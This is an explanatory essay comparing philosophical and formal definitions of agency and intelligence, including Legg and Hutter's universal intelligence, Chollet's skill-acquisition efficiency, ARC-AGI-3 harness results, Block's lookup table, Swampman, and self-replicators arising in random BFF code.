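In *Formal approaches to a definition of agents*, Biehl (2018) tries to define the parts of an agent mathematically. He starts by asking how one region of space can contain something that acts while another doesn't, if the same laws of physics determine everything everywhere. He therefore studies simple artificial universes made of many variables, each of which changes according to fixed probabilities. One example is the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by the same rule everywhere.

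His individuals are patterns spread over both space and time, in which every part makes every other part more likely. For any way of dividing a pattern into parts, one can calculate:

integration = log₂ [P(whole pattern) / (P(part 1) × P(part 2) × …)]

Suppose two coins always land the same way up. The probability of two heads is 1/2, but it would be 1/4 if the coins were independent. The integration is therefore log₂((1/2)/(1/4)), or 1 bit. If we add a third coin that is independent of both, separating it from the pair gives an integration of 0. Biehl takes the lowest value over all divisions, so the three coins score 0 and don't form an individual.

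Including time in the pattern helps with individuals that move. Some patterns in the Game of Life, called gliders, travel across the grid. If two gliders collide and one comes out, a method that looks at each moment separately can't determine which glider it is. Evaluating whole histories removes the need to match up the moments afterwards.

Biehl also defines action and perception for these individuals, but he doesn't define the pursuit of goals, so his account formalizes only part of what Barandiaran and colleagues require. He acknowledges that soap bubbles are individuals by his measure, because their parts also make one another more likely, but are not agents.

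### Anticipation and changing rules

A candle flame is a harder case than a soap bubble because it helps keep itself going, as its heat melts and vaporizes the wax it burns. In *A Matter of Time*, López-Díaz and Gershenson (2026) argue that accounts based on stability are too permissive, because flames, hurricanes and thermostats can all be stable. They cite Barandiaran and colleagues as an example. This seems unfair to Barandiaran and colleagues, whose three conditions exclude the thermostat and probably also the flame, which can't adjust how it burns to suit its needs.

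López-Díaz and Gershenson separate four properties that people often confuse:

- An autonomous system regenerates the parts and processes that keep it going, using matter and energy from outside.
- A goal-directed system tends to maintain the conditions it needs to survive.
- An agent also adjusts its dealings with its environment in the light of what may happen later.
- An open-ended system can change what its possibilities are, for example by developing new senses or new norms.

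They connect self-maintenance with anticipation. An enzyme in a cell eventually breaks down, and other processes have to replace it before the cell runs short. Those processes depend on parts that also wear out, so a cell can survive only if it provides now for what it will need later. This anticipation doesn't require a separate prediction mechanism. Migrating birds, for example, leave when the length of the day changes, which matters to them mainly because of the season that follows.

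Anticipation alone would be a poor test of agency, because some modern thermostats predict temperature changes and adjust the heating early, yet they don't maintain themselves. A virus is another difficult case. It isn't autonomous by itself, since outside a host it can't regenerate what it needs to continue, but it can take part in agent-like processes inside a cell. López-Díaz and Gershenson think that a synthetic, nonliving system could be an agent if it regenerated itself, had norms based on its own survival, and anticipated future conditions. No ordinary machine meets all three conditions.

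*A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (Kagan, Earp and colleagues, 2025) offers a proposal that is easier to measure. It divides systems into three classes by how they process information.

- Class I systems react to the current input and have no memory, as in a simple reflex.
- Class II systems have a memory, but what they do with their inputs follows a fixed rule.
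- Class III systems change their own rule as a result of what they have done.

Only systems in Class III can be agents, though not all of them are. In the simplest version, a system applies a rule T to its input I to produce a response R, and then uses that response to update the rule:

Rₜ = Tₜ(Iₜ) + noise

Tₜ₊₁ = G(Tₜ, Rₜ)

Kagan and colleagues simulated one system from each class and plotted its output against a regularly repeating input. The thermostat's output switched between two fixed responses. For Class II they used a memristor, an electrical component whose resistance depends on the voltages it has received in the past. Its plot repeatedly traced the same loop. For Class III they added a mechanism that slowly adjusts the memristor's sensitivity, and the loop drifted over time. The modified memristor is clearly not an agent, so the condition is at most necessary for agency, not sufficient.

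The classes are less clear than the plots suggest. Kagan and colleagues put on/off thermostats in Class I and "bang-bang" thermostats in Class II, although engineers commonly use these names for the same kind of control. A thermostat that turns on at 19 °C and off at 21 °C does have a little memory, because at 20 °C it continues whatever it was doing. Kagan and colleagues also put recurrent neural networks, which carry information from one step to the next, in Class III, but a trained network applies a fixed rule to its inputs and memory, which sounds like Class II. The equations have a similar problem. Because G never changes, one could call T part of the system's memory and say the system has followed a fixed rule all along.

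### Goals from outside

A mouse meets both the causal and the biological criteria for agency, and a finished thermostat meets neither. Some other systems meet only one.

| System | Adapts if its actions have different effects | Maintains itself and has norms of its own |
|---|---|---|
| Thermostat with its designers | Yes | Only the designers do |
| Network during training | Yes | No |
| Single bacterium | Probably not, when swimming | Yes |

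The bacterium is perhaps the most surprising case. If a biologist altered it to turn more often, instead of less often, when sugar was increasing, it would drift away from its food and probably couldn't relearn how to swim towards it. Selection might correct the fault over many generations, but the individual bacterium would fail the causal test much as the thermostat does. A biologist who considers bacteria the clearest examples of simple agents would see this as a serious defect in the test.

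The deeper disagreement is about whether a goal that came from outside can be a system's own. A defender of the causal definition can argue that a goal's origin makes no difference to what the system will do. If engineers reward a program for getting clicks and its usual methods stop working, it will learn new ones with further training. Its users have as much reason to worry as if the program had invented the goal. Kenton and colleagues wrote their definition with the concern that a system that pursues a goal competently may do harm in situations its designers didn't expect. People also get many of their goals from parents, employers and natural selection, and we usually still consider those goals their own.

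A defender of the biological view can accept all this about where goals come from. Barandiaran and colleagues allow that an agent's evolution and development may depend heavily on other agents, but they care about what sustains the norm now. If people stopped caring about a room's temperature, 20 °C would be no better for the thermostat than 5 °C, but food would still be better for a bacterium than poison. Someone who found the thermostat with the rewired heater could call it a broken heating system or an excellent cooling system, and nothing about the device itself would show which description was right, though some philosophers would decide by looking at its history. The best argument for the biological view is that it explains how a system can fail by its own standards and not just by its users' standards.

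Supporters of the causal view can answer that many goals have nothing to do with staying alive. A hunger striker may starve for a political cause, and that goal is as much her own as any other. Supporters of the biological view reply that things other than bodies can maintain themselves. Barandiaran traces agency from primitive cells to human autonomy, and Tomczyk discusses "sensorimotor autonomy", which concerns patterns of perceiving and acting. A habit such as smoking can sustain itself while harming the body, and a commitment to a cause might sustain itself in a similar way. This reply is reasonable, but it makes machines harder to exclude. If a pattern of behaviour can have its own norms, a program whose activity preserves its way of working might have them too, even if it never makes a physical part.

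Suppose engineers build a robot that makes all its own parts, finds its own fuel and avoids danger. The engineers chose survival as its goal, but by López-Díaz and Gershenson's standard, the goal could still be the robot's own. Suppose also that a company gives bacteria a gene for making insulin. The bacteria are agents by the biological criterion, but making insulin isn't their goal, because it uses their energy and benefits only the company's customers. People gave each system its task, but only the robot needs to perform that task to survive. A causal theorist would instead ask whether the robot or the bacteria would act differently if their actions stopped producing the same result.

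## Definitions of intelligence compared

A bacterium is an agent by the biological criterion, but few people would call it intelligent. Legg and Hutter (2007) remark in *Universal Intelligence* that if survival or number of offspring were the measure of success, bacteria might be the most intelligent life on Earth. Other definitions are based on success at many tasks, low use of resources, quick learning or a human range of abilities. Some of these apply only to things that pursue goals, while others could also apply to a system that only answers questions.

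### Reward across many environments

Legg and Hutter, both AI researchers, started from definitions by psychologists and other experts. They summed up the common element as an agent's "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments." To make this mathematical, they describe an exchange in which the environment sends an observation and a reward, and the agent replies with an action. In one of their examples, the environment tosses two coins, and the agent guesses the number of heads and keeps the coins if it is right. The agent should always guess one if the coins are fair, but if they are biased, an intelligent agent would notice the pattern after a while and change its guess.

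The agent's score is a sum over every environment that a computer could simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent, μ is an environment, and V is the total reward the agent can expect there. K is the environment's complexity, meaning the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. Each additional bit halves the environment's weight.

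Suppose there were only two environments. An agent earns a reward of 0.5 in one with a complexity of 2, and a reward of 1 in one with a complexity of 5:

(2⁻² × 0.5) + (2⁻⁵ × 1) = 0.125 + 0.031 ≈ 0.156

The agent did twice as well in the complex environment, but that success contributes only a fifth of its score.

There are infinitely many environments, so they can't all have the same weight. Legg and Hutter give simple ones more weight because of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. Someone who sees 2, 4, 6, 8 expects 10 next, although the formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 fits the same four numbers and gives 58. Weighting simple environments more heavily rewards agents that prefer simple hypotheses. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports connecting intelligence with good decisions in many environments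 but rejects this appeal to Occam's razor.

Adding up scores from many environments also reduces the effect of luck. Legg and Hutter imagine a game in which a player gets $10 for each "yes" and nothing for each "no". Any sensible player is saying "yes" by the thirteenth round, when the questioner shoots anyone who says it. A player who hasn't noticed the pattern might say "no" and survive, but would do badly in most other games.

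The formula measures general ability, so Deep Blue, the IBM computer that played chess against Garry Kasparov, gets a very low score. Chess is only one fairly complex environment among many, and Deep Blue would be useless if someone changed the rules. A simple program that records which actions have brought rewards, and usually repeats the best one, scores higher.

Legg and Hutter's definition requires less agency than it seems to. In the formula, an "agent" is only a policy, so it doesn't need a world model or a representation of its goal. The environment sets the goal through its rewards. However, the system does have to act, and one that ignored the rewards would do badly even if it fully understood its environment. Legg and Hutter concede that something without a goal might be intelligent "in an abstract sense", but reply that its intelligence would be unobservable and of no practical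 consequence. This is a good reason for engineers to study systems with goals, but it doesn't show that intelligence requires a goal.

Some intelligence tests require only prediction. In José Hernández-Orallo's C-Test, test-takers give the next letter in sequences such as a, d, g, j (the answer is m), which are graded for difficulty with a formal measure of complexity. Legg and Hutter criticize the test for being passive, because success in the real world takes more than being an "insightful spectator".

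### The choice of reference machine

The length of a program depends on the computer that runs it. Legg and Hutter measure complexity on an idealized computer called the reference machine. Switching to another machine changes each complexity by at most a fixed number of bits, but even this can reverse a ranking of agents. Suppose agent A is the one that scored 0.156, and agent B earns a reward of 1 in the first environment and nothing in the second. On another machine, the first environment has a complexity of 5 and the second a complexity of 2.

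| | Score on the first machine | Score on the second machine |
|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 0.156 | 0.266 |
| Agent B | 0.250 | 0.031 |

In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter (2015) prove that for any policy a computer can follow, even doing nothing, there is a reference machine on which that policy scores almost as high as possible. They choose a machine that gives great weight to an environment in which any departure from the policy leads to "hell", where the reward is 0 forever.

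The same trick also affects AIXI, Hutter's theoretical agent, which gets the highest possible score on its own reference machine. AIXI weighs every environment it might be in and picks the action with the highest expected reward. If it initially assigns hell a high probability, it may never try the action that would show that hell doesn't exist. A predictor, by contrast, sees the right answer whatever it guesses, so changing the reference machine adds only a limited number of errors. This gives a definition based on prediction an advantage over one based on action.

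Legg and Hutter had already acknowledged that rankings could change with the reference machine, but they expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents if the machine was simple. Leike and Hutter agree that the machines in their proofs are unnatural, but nobody has found a satisfactory way to define a natural one. One could require that a standard computer can imitate the machine with a short program, but then someone has to choose the standard computer. The objection is serious for the claim that the formula is universal, but less so for the underlying idea, since an agent that succeeds in many varied environments will look capable under most reasonable weightings.

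### Dividing by resources

Yudkowsky defines intelligence as efficient optimization across domains. He proposes measuring how much a system optimizes, in bits, and then dividing by the resources it used:

intelligence = optimization power / resources used

Measuring optimization relative to the resources used distinguishes intelligence from wealth or power, which can also produce unlikely results. If only one of a safe's 1,048,576 combinations opens it, opening it takes 20 bits of optimization. One burglar listens to the lock and needs 50 tries. Another pays a large crew to go through the combinations, which takes about 524,000 tries on average. Both open the safe, but the first achieves 0.4 bits per try and the second about 0.00004. Intelligence tests also limit differences in resources by giving everyone the same time and no calculators, although they can't remove differences in education.

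Natural selection does badly by this definition, because it used billions of years and huge numbers of organisms. One commenter objected that evolution has produced better ways of evolving, such as sexual reproduction, and considered this a very alien kind of intelligence. Yudkowsky can accept these improvements and still say that a human engineer needs far fewer resources.

The requirement to work across domains excludes narrow experts. A tiger, for example, hunts well but has no defence against poisoned meat. The commenter who defended evolution thought people fall for financial bubbles in much the same way. Yudkowsky replied that a person can at least think of fighting back against a bad investment, whereas the tiger doesn't understand what is happening to it.

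Dividing output by resources is harder to defend. The burglars used only one resource, tries, but most tasks use a mixture of time, energy, materials and knowledge, and there is no obvious way to add these together. An economist might instead ask how much the output changes when each input changes, but would still have to decide which inputs count as intelligence. Yudkowsky answered that output is also hard to measure, especially for a new hypothesis or drug. He added that an intelligent system may find a route to its goal that skips the usual steps, which makes a fixed list of inputs and outputs less useful.

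Dividing by resources also gives some odd rankings. Suppose a supercomputer reasons like a nine-year-old, and a phone using a thousandth of the resources reasons like an eight-year-old. Most people would call the supercomputer more intelligent, but the phone has the better ratio. Legg and Hutter similarly argue that nobody would consider a rat with human abilities more intelligent than a human just because its brain was smaller. These examples suggest that efficiency is more useful for comparing systems with similar abilities than for defining intelligence.

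Yudkowsky's definition requires goals, because a system has to steer the future towards outcomes that rank high in its preferences. A reader asked about a machine that works out what its user wants and recommends a near-optimal plan. Such a machine seems intelligent, but it has no preferences of its own and leaves the steering to the user. The same reader asked whether Deep Blue would stop being intelligent at chess if nobody moved the pieces for it. The reply was that without any output, nobody could distinguish it from a heavy metal box. That is true for someone who looks only at its behaviour, but an engineer could find the chosen moves in its memory.

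The computer scientist Pei Wang includes limited resources in his definition of intelligence, but doesn't divide performance by them. His 1995 definition, quoted by Legg and Hutter, describes intelligence as the ability to adapt to an environment while having "insufficient knowledge and resources." A doctor in an emergency works under this condition because she has to decide before all the test results arrive. AIXI doesn't meet the condition, since it would need unlimited computing power. The definition requires an "information processing agent" that adapts, but doesn't mention goals.

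Legg and Hutter call resource limits in a definition of intelligence "either superfluous, or wrong". They argue that if every real system has limited resources, the definition doesn't need to mention them. If someone discovered a vastly more powerful kind of computer, it would be odd to say that the resulting machines weren't intelligent. But the limits matter in thought experiments, where philosophers can imagine machines of any size.

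### Learning from little experience

François Chollet's *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills from experience, taking account of what it already knew, how much practice it had and how different the new situations are from those it practised on. *On the link between conscious function and general intelligence in humans and machines* (2022) expresses this roughly as the speed of learning divided by experience, knowledge and built-in structure.

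Suppose two systems learn to recognize a disease in X-rays, and both reach 95% accuracy, but one needed a thousand examples and the other a million. If they began with the same knowledge and faced equally unfamiliar test cases, the first is more intelligent by Chollet's definition because it used its experience more efficiently, though the two are equally skilled. The comparison would be unfair if the first system's designers had programmed in the signs of the disease. Chollet warns that developers can achieve any level of performance if they can build in unlimited knowledge.

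His formal version separates the intelligent system from the "skill program" that it produces:

1. The system produces a program for the task.
2. The program responds to a situation, and the task returns a score and some feedback.
3. The system uses the feedback to produce a better program, and the cycle repeats.
4. An examiner freezes the last program and tests it on new situations, without any more help from the system.

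For a neural network that plays a game, the training procedure is the intelligent system and the finished network is only the skill program. Kenton and colleagues similarly counted the training process as an agent but generally did not count the finished network as one.

Chollet's definition requires very little agency. It needs a scoring rule, but a response can be as simple as a label on an X-ray, with no effect on which X-ray comes next. Chollet assumes that the system's goal is to produce skilled programs and doesn't try to explain why it would pursue that goal.

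He doesn't claim that this is the only correct definition. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) doubts that the everyday idea of intelligence reduces to efficient learning, but accepts that efficient learning is a sign of it. Children, for example, learn quickly but make reasoning mistakes that adults avoid, and it is unclear whether children or adults should count as more intelligent. Legg and Hutter's measure gives some credit both for learning quickly and for knowing what to do from the start, because each helps an agent collect more reward.

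Chollet rejects the idea of measuring all intelligence on one scale. He thinks a test needs a definite range of tasks, and that researchers can currently assess only the range of tasks people care about. He therefore wants tests that assume only what humans are probably born with, such as the ideas that objects persist and some things pursue goals.

### A profile of human abilities

Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, also take humans as the standard. They define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that matches or exceeds the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. They score AI on ten abilities taken from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists developed from more than a century of research into how people's scores on different tests are related. Each ability contributes up to 10% of the total score. The table gives the scores for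 two OpenAI models.

| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | 2% | 4% |
| Storing long-term memories | 0% | 0% |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | 3% | 3% |
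| **Total** | **27%** | **57%** |

Both models scored zero for storing long-term memories. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that a system could score 90% overall and still be badly impaired by a kind of amnesia, so they recommend reporting the whole profile. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) argues that general intelligence requires adequate ability in every area, because an extreme weakness in one usually impairs the whole. GPT-5's ordinary average is 57%, but its zero for memory storage makes its geometric mean, the tenth root of the ten scores multiplied together, zero.

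The profile includes planning, but it doesn't require a system to have goals of its own. Hendrycks and colleagues use a separate category, "Self-Sustaining AI", for systems that can operate indefinitely, acquire resources and defend their existence, which might arrive before or after AGI. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) notes that the definition excludes autonomous agency but leaves unclear whether performing well when prompted is enough. This matters because a system that can plan a month's work on request may be unable to carry it out alone.

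### A model and its software

Hendrycks and colleagues also describe "capability contortions", in which one of a system's strengths masks a weakness. For example, developers may give a model a very long text to work from because the model can't form lasting memories. This makes it hard to tell whether a test measures the model's own abilities or the developers' workarounds.

Two scores for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra made this problem clear in September 2026. They came from ARC-AGI-3, the latest in a series of tests that began with Chollet's 2019 paper. The test consists of unfamiliar turn-based games with no instructions, so a player has to explore, work out the goal and plan. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports results for two harnesses, which are software that connects the model to the game. With the Standard harness, the model keeps only the notes it chooses to write. The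 Provider Adapter also preserves its hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Astra's best scores were therefore 62.7% and 99.9%. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra did much better with the Provider Adapter and no reasoning effort than with the Standard harness and maximum effort. OpenAI had already reported a similar effect for an earlier model in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026).

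ARC Prize thinks a future AGI should be able to manage with the Standard harness, which also lets ARC Prize compare different companies' models under the same conditions. The argument for the other harness is that people who play the games remember what they were thinking a moment ago, and a test that interrupted their memory after every move would underestimate them. The two scores measure different systems, so anyone making a claim about "Astra's intelligence" has to specify which system they mean.

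How Astra compares with humans also depends heavily on which resource one counts. With the Provider Adapter at maximum effort, Astra used fewer moves than the median human on 96% of levels. Moves measure experience, so this is impressive by Chollet's definition. Humans probably still use far less energy. ARC Prize estimates that the electricity equivalent of the brain's energy costs less than a tenth of a cent per game, while Astra's run cost $17,332 in total. Counting moves also leaves out everything the model learned in training. In his 2019 paper, Chollet advises against using such a test for systems with much more built-in knowledge than people have. The unfamiliar games reduce this problem but do not remove it, and ARC Prize does not claim that Astra is AGI.

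### Block's lookup table

The philosopher Ned Block raised a more basic problem for behavioural tests in 1981. His target was the Turing test, in which a machine passes if human judges can't distinguish its typed conversation from a person's. The argument runs as follows:

1. A test of limited length allows only a finite number of possible conversations.
2. A large enough table could therefore contain a sensible reply for every point in every conversation.
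3. A machine that only looked up these replies would pass.
4. Looking up stored replies doesn't take intelligence.
5. Passing the test therefore doesn't prove that a machine is intelligent.

Block's argument requires only that the table be logically possible, so the fact that it would be too large to build doesn't refute it. Making the test longer doesn't avoid the problem, since a larger table would pass it.

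Legg and Hutter reject the claim that the table isn't intelligent. If a machine can solve a huge range of problems in many environments, they don't care whether it uses a clever algorithm or an absurdly large table. Leike and Hutter show how well a table can score on a version of the formula in which later rewards count for less. If each reward counts 5% less than the one before, a table of any policy's first 200 moves scores within 0.00004 of the policy itself. But even if the environment could send only two different signals, the table would need about 8 × 10⁵⁹ entries for the last move alone. Legg and Hutter's answer is consistent and suits engineers who want to know what a machine can do, but it won't persuade anyone who thinks intelligence depends partly on how a machine produces its answers.

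Another reply, proposed by David Dowe, is to add to the Turing test a requirement that the machine have a compressed representation of its subject. A program that can add any two numbers meets this requirement, but a table of every sum doesn't. Dividing by resources, as Yudkowsky does, has a similar effect if storage counts as a resource. If only time counts, the table may look very efficient, because looking up an answer can be quick.

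Chollet's definition excludes the table because all its skill was there from the start. A table of a person's responses also includes her improvement with practice, so an examiner has to know what the machine already contained to see that it learned nothing. Wang's definition excludes the table too, because the table never adapts and would need almost unlimited storage.

Hendrycks and colleagues want to find out whether a system has the underlying abilities, but they test for these with tasks, and Block's complete table would pass them all. They recommend rewording questions to catch companies that train models on the test answers. Rewording can expose real systems that have memorized a few thousand answers, but Block's table would already contain the reworded questions and their answers.

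Block's argument is strong against anyone who defines intelligence by behaviour alone and thinks the table is unintelligent. Giving up either view avoids the argument. Legg and Hutter give up the view that the table is unintelligent, while Yudkowsky, Wang and Chollet also consider the resources used to produce the behaviour or how the system acquired it.

| Definition | Needs goals | Needs action | Counts cost | Giant lookup table |
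|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legg and Hutter | Yes, but the environment supplies them | Yes | Only slow learning | Intelligent |
| Yudkowsky | Yes, as a ranking of outcomes | Yes | Yes, all resources | Barely intelligent, if storage counts |
| Wang | Not stated | Yes, it has to adapt | Yes, as a limit on knowledge and resources | Not intelligent |
| Chollet | Only a scoring rule | Only responses to a task | Yes, experience and built-in knowledge | Not intelligent |
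| Hendrycks and colleagues | No | Only responses to a task | Only speed | Passes the tests |

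## Whether every mind comes from optimization

Whether or not a giant lookup table would be intelligent, anyone who found one that conversed like a person would want to know where it came from. The same question applies to brains, and one common answer is that all such things must come from optimization. The argument has four steps:

1. Only a tiny share of the possible arrangements of matter would behave like a mind.
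2. If something hits such a small target, there must be an explanation other than luck.
3. Only optimization hits such small targets reliably.
4. Every mind therefore comes from optimization.

In his essay *Optimization* (2008), Yudkowsky uses a car to illustrate how small the target is. A Toyota Corolla contains roughly 10²⁹ atoms, and someone who tried a new random arrangement of them at every instant would wait many times the age of the universe to get even a wagon. Yudkowsky writes that people usually object to this because creationists make the same argument about rabbits. He agrees that shaking a box of atoms won't produce a rabbit. The creationists' mistake is to overlook natural selection, which keeps the chance mutations that help and builds on them.

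Keeping partial successes greatly reduces the number of attempts a search needs. Someone who sets 100 switches at random will need about 10³⁰ attempts on average to get them all up. Someone who resets only the switches that are still down will finish in about eight rounds. This works only if each correct switch is an improvement by itself. Natural selection never turned the human retina round because the steps along the way would not each have been an improvement.

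### How small the target is

The size of the target depends on the set someone draws from. A lookup table needs one row for every combination of inputs, so three yes-or-no inputs require 2³ = 8 rows. With 100 inputs, it needs 2¹⁰⁰ rows, or about 1.3 × 10³⁰, and 100 is far fewer than the roughly one million nerve fibres that carry signals from a single human eye to the brain.

There are far more possible tables than rows. If each row contains only a yes or a no, there are 2⁸ = 256 ways to fill in eight rows, and 2 to the power of 1.3 × 10³⁰ ways to fill in the larger table. Drawing one particular table of that size by luck would score 1.3 × 10³⁰ bits on Yudkowsky's measure. Many tables would produce good conversation, so the target is larger than one table, but it is still far too small to hit by luck.

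Drawing programs at random and running them gives much better odds than drawing tables at random. Suppose a 200-bit program answers yes whenever most of its 100 inputs are yes. It gives the same answers as a table with 1.3 × 10³⁰ rows. Random bits would produce the program about once in 10⁶⁰ tries, which is far more likely than drawing the table but still hopeless in practice. The claim that minds are rare is very plausible, but nobody can say how rare they are, because nobody knows how short a program for a mind could be.

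### Where the lookup table came from

In *GAZP vs. GLUT*, Yudkowsky borrows a game that the physicist Richard Feynman played with his father. They asked what makes a wind-up toy go, and traced the energy from the spring to the child who wound it, then to the child's food, and finally to the sun. Yudkowsky traces improbability the same way. If someone computed the lookup table from a description of a brain, the table's improbability traces back to the brain.

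Suppose instead that a factory makes every possible table and a device picks out one that talks like a person. The factory doesn't explain the choice, because it makes the useless tables too. If the device picks the right table by design, the device is the source of the conversation, and Yudkowsky thinks the device is probably conscious.

A philosopher can insist that someone drew the table by pure luck. Yudkowsky answers that the improbability then comes from the philosopher, who chose this table out of all the possible ones and asked us to imagine it. That choice explains why people are discussing the table, but in the imagined world the table still exists by luck. Yudkowsky also considers a real lucky draw and thinks the table wouldn't be conscious, though one reader said he had no problem with a conscious table. If Legg and Hutter are right that such a table could be intelligent, then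 an intelligence could come from a lucky draw rather than from optimization.

### Minds that arise by chance

Swampman is a stronger counterexample because no one can object that he lacks the internal structure of a mind. In 1987 the philosopher Donald Davidson imagined lightning striking a swamp and, by chance, creating a molecule-for-molecule copy of him. The copy has a brain identical to Davidson's, with the same world model and ability to plan, but no ancestors, childhood or designer.

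Physicists discuss a similar case called a Boltzmann brain. If particles move at random for long enough, they will occasionally form a complete brain with false memories of a life. The forum post *Teleosemantics & Swampman* compares the two cases and describes Swampman as vastly improbable but not strictly impossible. That possibility refutes the claim that there must be an explanation other than luck. The argument can support only the weaker conclusion that any mind we come across almost certainly came from optimization.

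That weaker conclusion is still very strong. Suppose someone finds a machine that correctly answers 100 unrelated yes-or-no questions. A machine answering at random would do this once in 2¹⁰⁰ tries on average. Even if the finder had put the chance that optimization had produced a machine able to answer them all at only one in a billion, she should now favor that explanation over luck by about 10²¹ to 1. A reader of the forum post argued similarly about Swampman that most people assembled at random would talk nonsense, so anyone who saw a sensible one appear in a swamp should first doubt their own sanity.

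The weaker conclusion applies to the minds we come across, but it may not hold for all minds that ever exist. In a universe that lasts forever, even extremely unlikely accidents happen repeatedly, and some cosmological models imply that Boltzmann brains outnumber evolved ones. Many physicists treat this as a reason to doubt the models, because a Boltzmann brain would have no reason to trust its memories, including those of the evidence for the models.

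Another way to save the original claim is to change what "optimized" means. *Teleosemantics & Swampman* calls a thing "historically-optimized" if an optimizer produced it, and "structurally-optimized" if assuming a purpose helps us predict what it is like. Swampman is structurally optimized, because assuming that his organs serve the usual biological purposes lets us predict them correctly. But so is a patch of gas whose atoms happen to spell "1+1=2" for an instant. The post treats the two meanings as a choice, but a claim about where minds come from needs the historical one, because the structural one doesn't depend on how a thing originated.

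### Whether thoughts need a history

Some philosophers deny that Swampman has thoughts. Ruth Millikan and Karen Neander hold that a trait's function depends on its past. A heart's function is to pump blood, not to make a thumping noise, because natural selection favoured hearts for pumping blood. Millikan and Neander then use functions to explain what thoughts are about. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* covers this approach.

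*Swampman, teleosemantics and kind essences* (Papineau, 2022) explains the theory with a frog. A signal from the frog's eye makes its tongue shoot out in a certain direction. The function of the tongue mechanism is to catch insects, and it succeeds only if an insect is there, so the signal means that there is an insect in that direction. On this theory, Swampman's brain states have no functions and mean nothing because they have no past, so he could say that the water is cold without having any belief about it.

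If this is right, every mind with thoughts must come from some kind of selection, though Papineau allows that learning and cultural inheritance may count as well as genetic selection. Many philosophers find this conclusion incredible. The philosophy paper *Teleosemantics and Swampman* (not the forum post) mentions an informal survey in which Swampman was the main reason the author's colleagues did not accept the theory.

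Papineau replies by comparing thought with water. People first recognized water by its look and taste, and scientists later discovered that it is H₂O. A liquid that looked and tasted the same but had a different composition would be fake water. Similarly, he argues, scientists have discovered that everything with thoughts has a history of selection, so Swampman would be a fake thinker.

The philosopher Peter Schulte objects that being H₂O makes something water because its composition explains how it behaves, whereas covering 71% of the Earth is only a further fact about water. He argues that a history of selection can't explain a thinker's current behavior in this way, since Swampman behaves identically without one. Papineau answers that a shared kind of history, rather than something inside each member, can unite a natural kind.

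However, Papineau grants that if the world contained many swamp creatures, selection couldn't be the essence of thought. His theory therefore relies on the fact that thinkers without a history of selection don't occur, so it is weak independent evidence for that fact. He also accepts that people can usefully study how thoughts work now without mentioning their history.

Others define functions without referring to history. *Rethinking Functions* defends the view that a trait's function is its regular contribution to a biological goal, such as survival. On this view, selection favours hearts because pumping blood is already their function, and Swampman's heart could have a function as soon as it was regularly keeping him alive. *Teleosemantics & Swampman* suggests a compromise in which Swampman's thoughts mean nothing at first but soon gain meaning as his brain corrects them against what he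 sees.

The non-historical view seems better for deciding whether something is intelligent. None of the definitions of intelligence compared earlier requires ancestors, and Swampman would do as well as Davidson on any test. The historical view is more plausible as an account of what thoughts are about.

### Replicators from random code

If minds come from optimization, the optimization has to start somewhere. Engineers design machines, and natural selection produced the engineers, but selection needs something that can already copy itself. *Computational Life* (Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues, 2024) investigated whether copying could start in random computer code.

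They filled a "soup" with 131,072 programs, each made of 64 random bytes. Their programming language, BFF, had only ten instructions, and any other byte did nothing. In each round, the computer joined programs in random pairs, ran each pair as a single program, and split the result in two again. Because the instructions could copy and change bytes, a program could rewrite itself or its partner. Nobody scored the programs, and the soup always contained the same number of them.

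In 40% of 1,000 runs, self-replicating programs took over the soup within 16,000 rounds. The takeovers were easy to detect because a soup full of copies compresses well. To check whether the replicators had been there from the start, the researchers did another 1,000 runs of only 128 rounds and found three takeovers. When they removed random mutations and fixed the order of the pairings, about half of the long runs still produced a takeover. They concluded that replicators arise mostly because programs modify themselves and one another.

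*BFF* (Knierim, Versari and colleagues, 2026) has since revised this conclusion. Some of the same researchers worked on it, and the group now had a way to detect individual replicators before they spread. Their test puts a program next to random bytes, runs the pair, and repeats this with the copy for five generations. It follows nine separate lines of copies and checks whether enough bytes survive. The table gives the average number of programs they tested before finding a replicator.

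| Source of the programs | Programs tested |
|---|---|
| Random bytes, all equally likely | 29 million |
| Programs interacting in the soup | 5 million |
| Random bytes, in proportions taken from the soup | 1.7 million |
| Random bytes, about half of them instructions | 450,000 |
| The same, with the byte 64 grouped with the instructions | 94,000 |

Programs are 64 bytes long, so the byte 64 makes it easier to line up a program with its neighbour for copying. Interaction found replicators about six times faster than uniform random bytes did, but random bytes in better proportions were faster still. Knierim and colleagues conclude that interaction isn't an unusually good way to find replicators, although replicators need it to spread. This agrees with older work by the computer scientist John Koza, who noticed that random search can find self-replicating programs in the language Lisp, according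 to *Self-replication and Computational Universality* (2025).

Yudkowsky's game applies here too. Going from 29 million tries to 94,000 saves about 8 bits, which came from researchers who knew which bytes were useful. The remaining 17 bits or so were luck. The choice of language also matters. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues tried SUBLEQ, a language with a single instruction, and saw no replicators after billions of executions. The shortest replicator they could write by hand took 60 bytes. They also tried a variant that allowed a 25-byte replicator, but none appeared there either.

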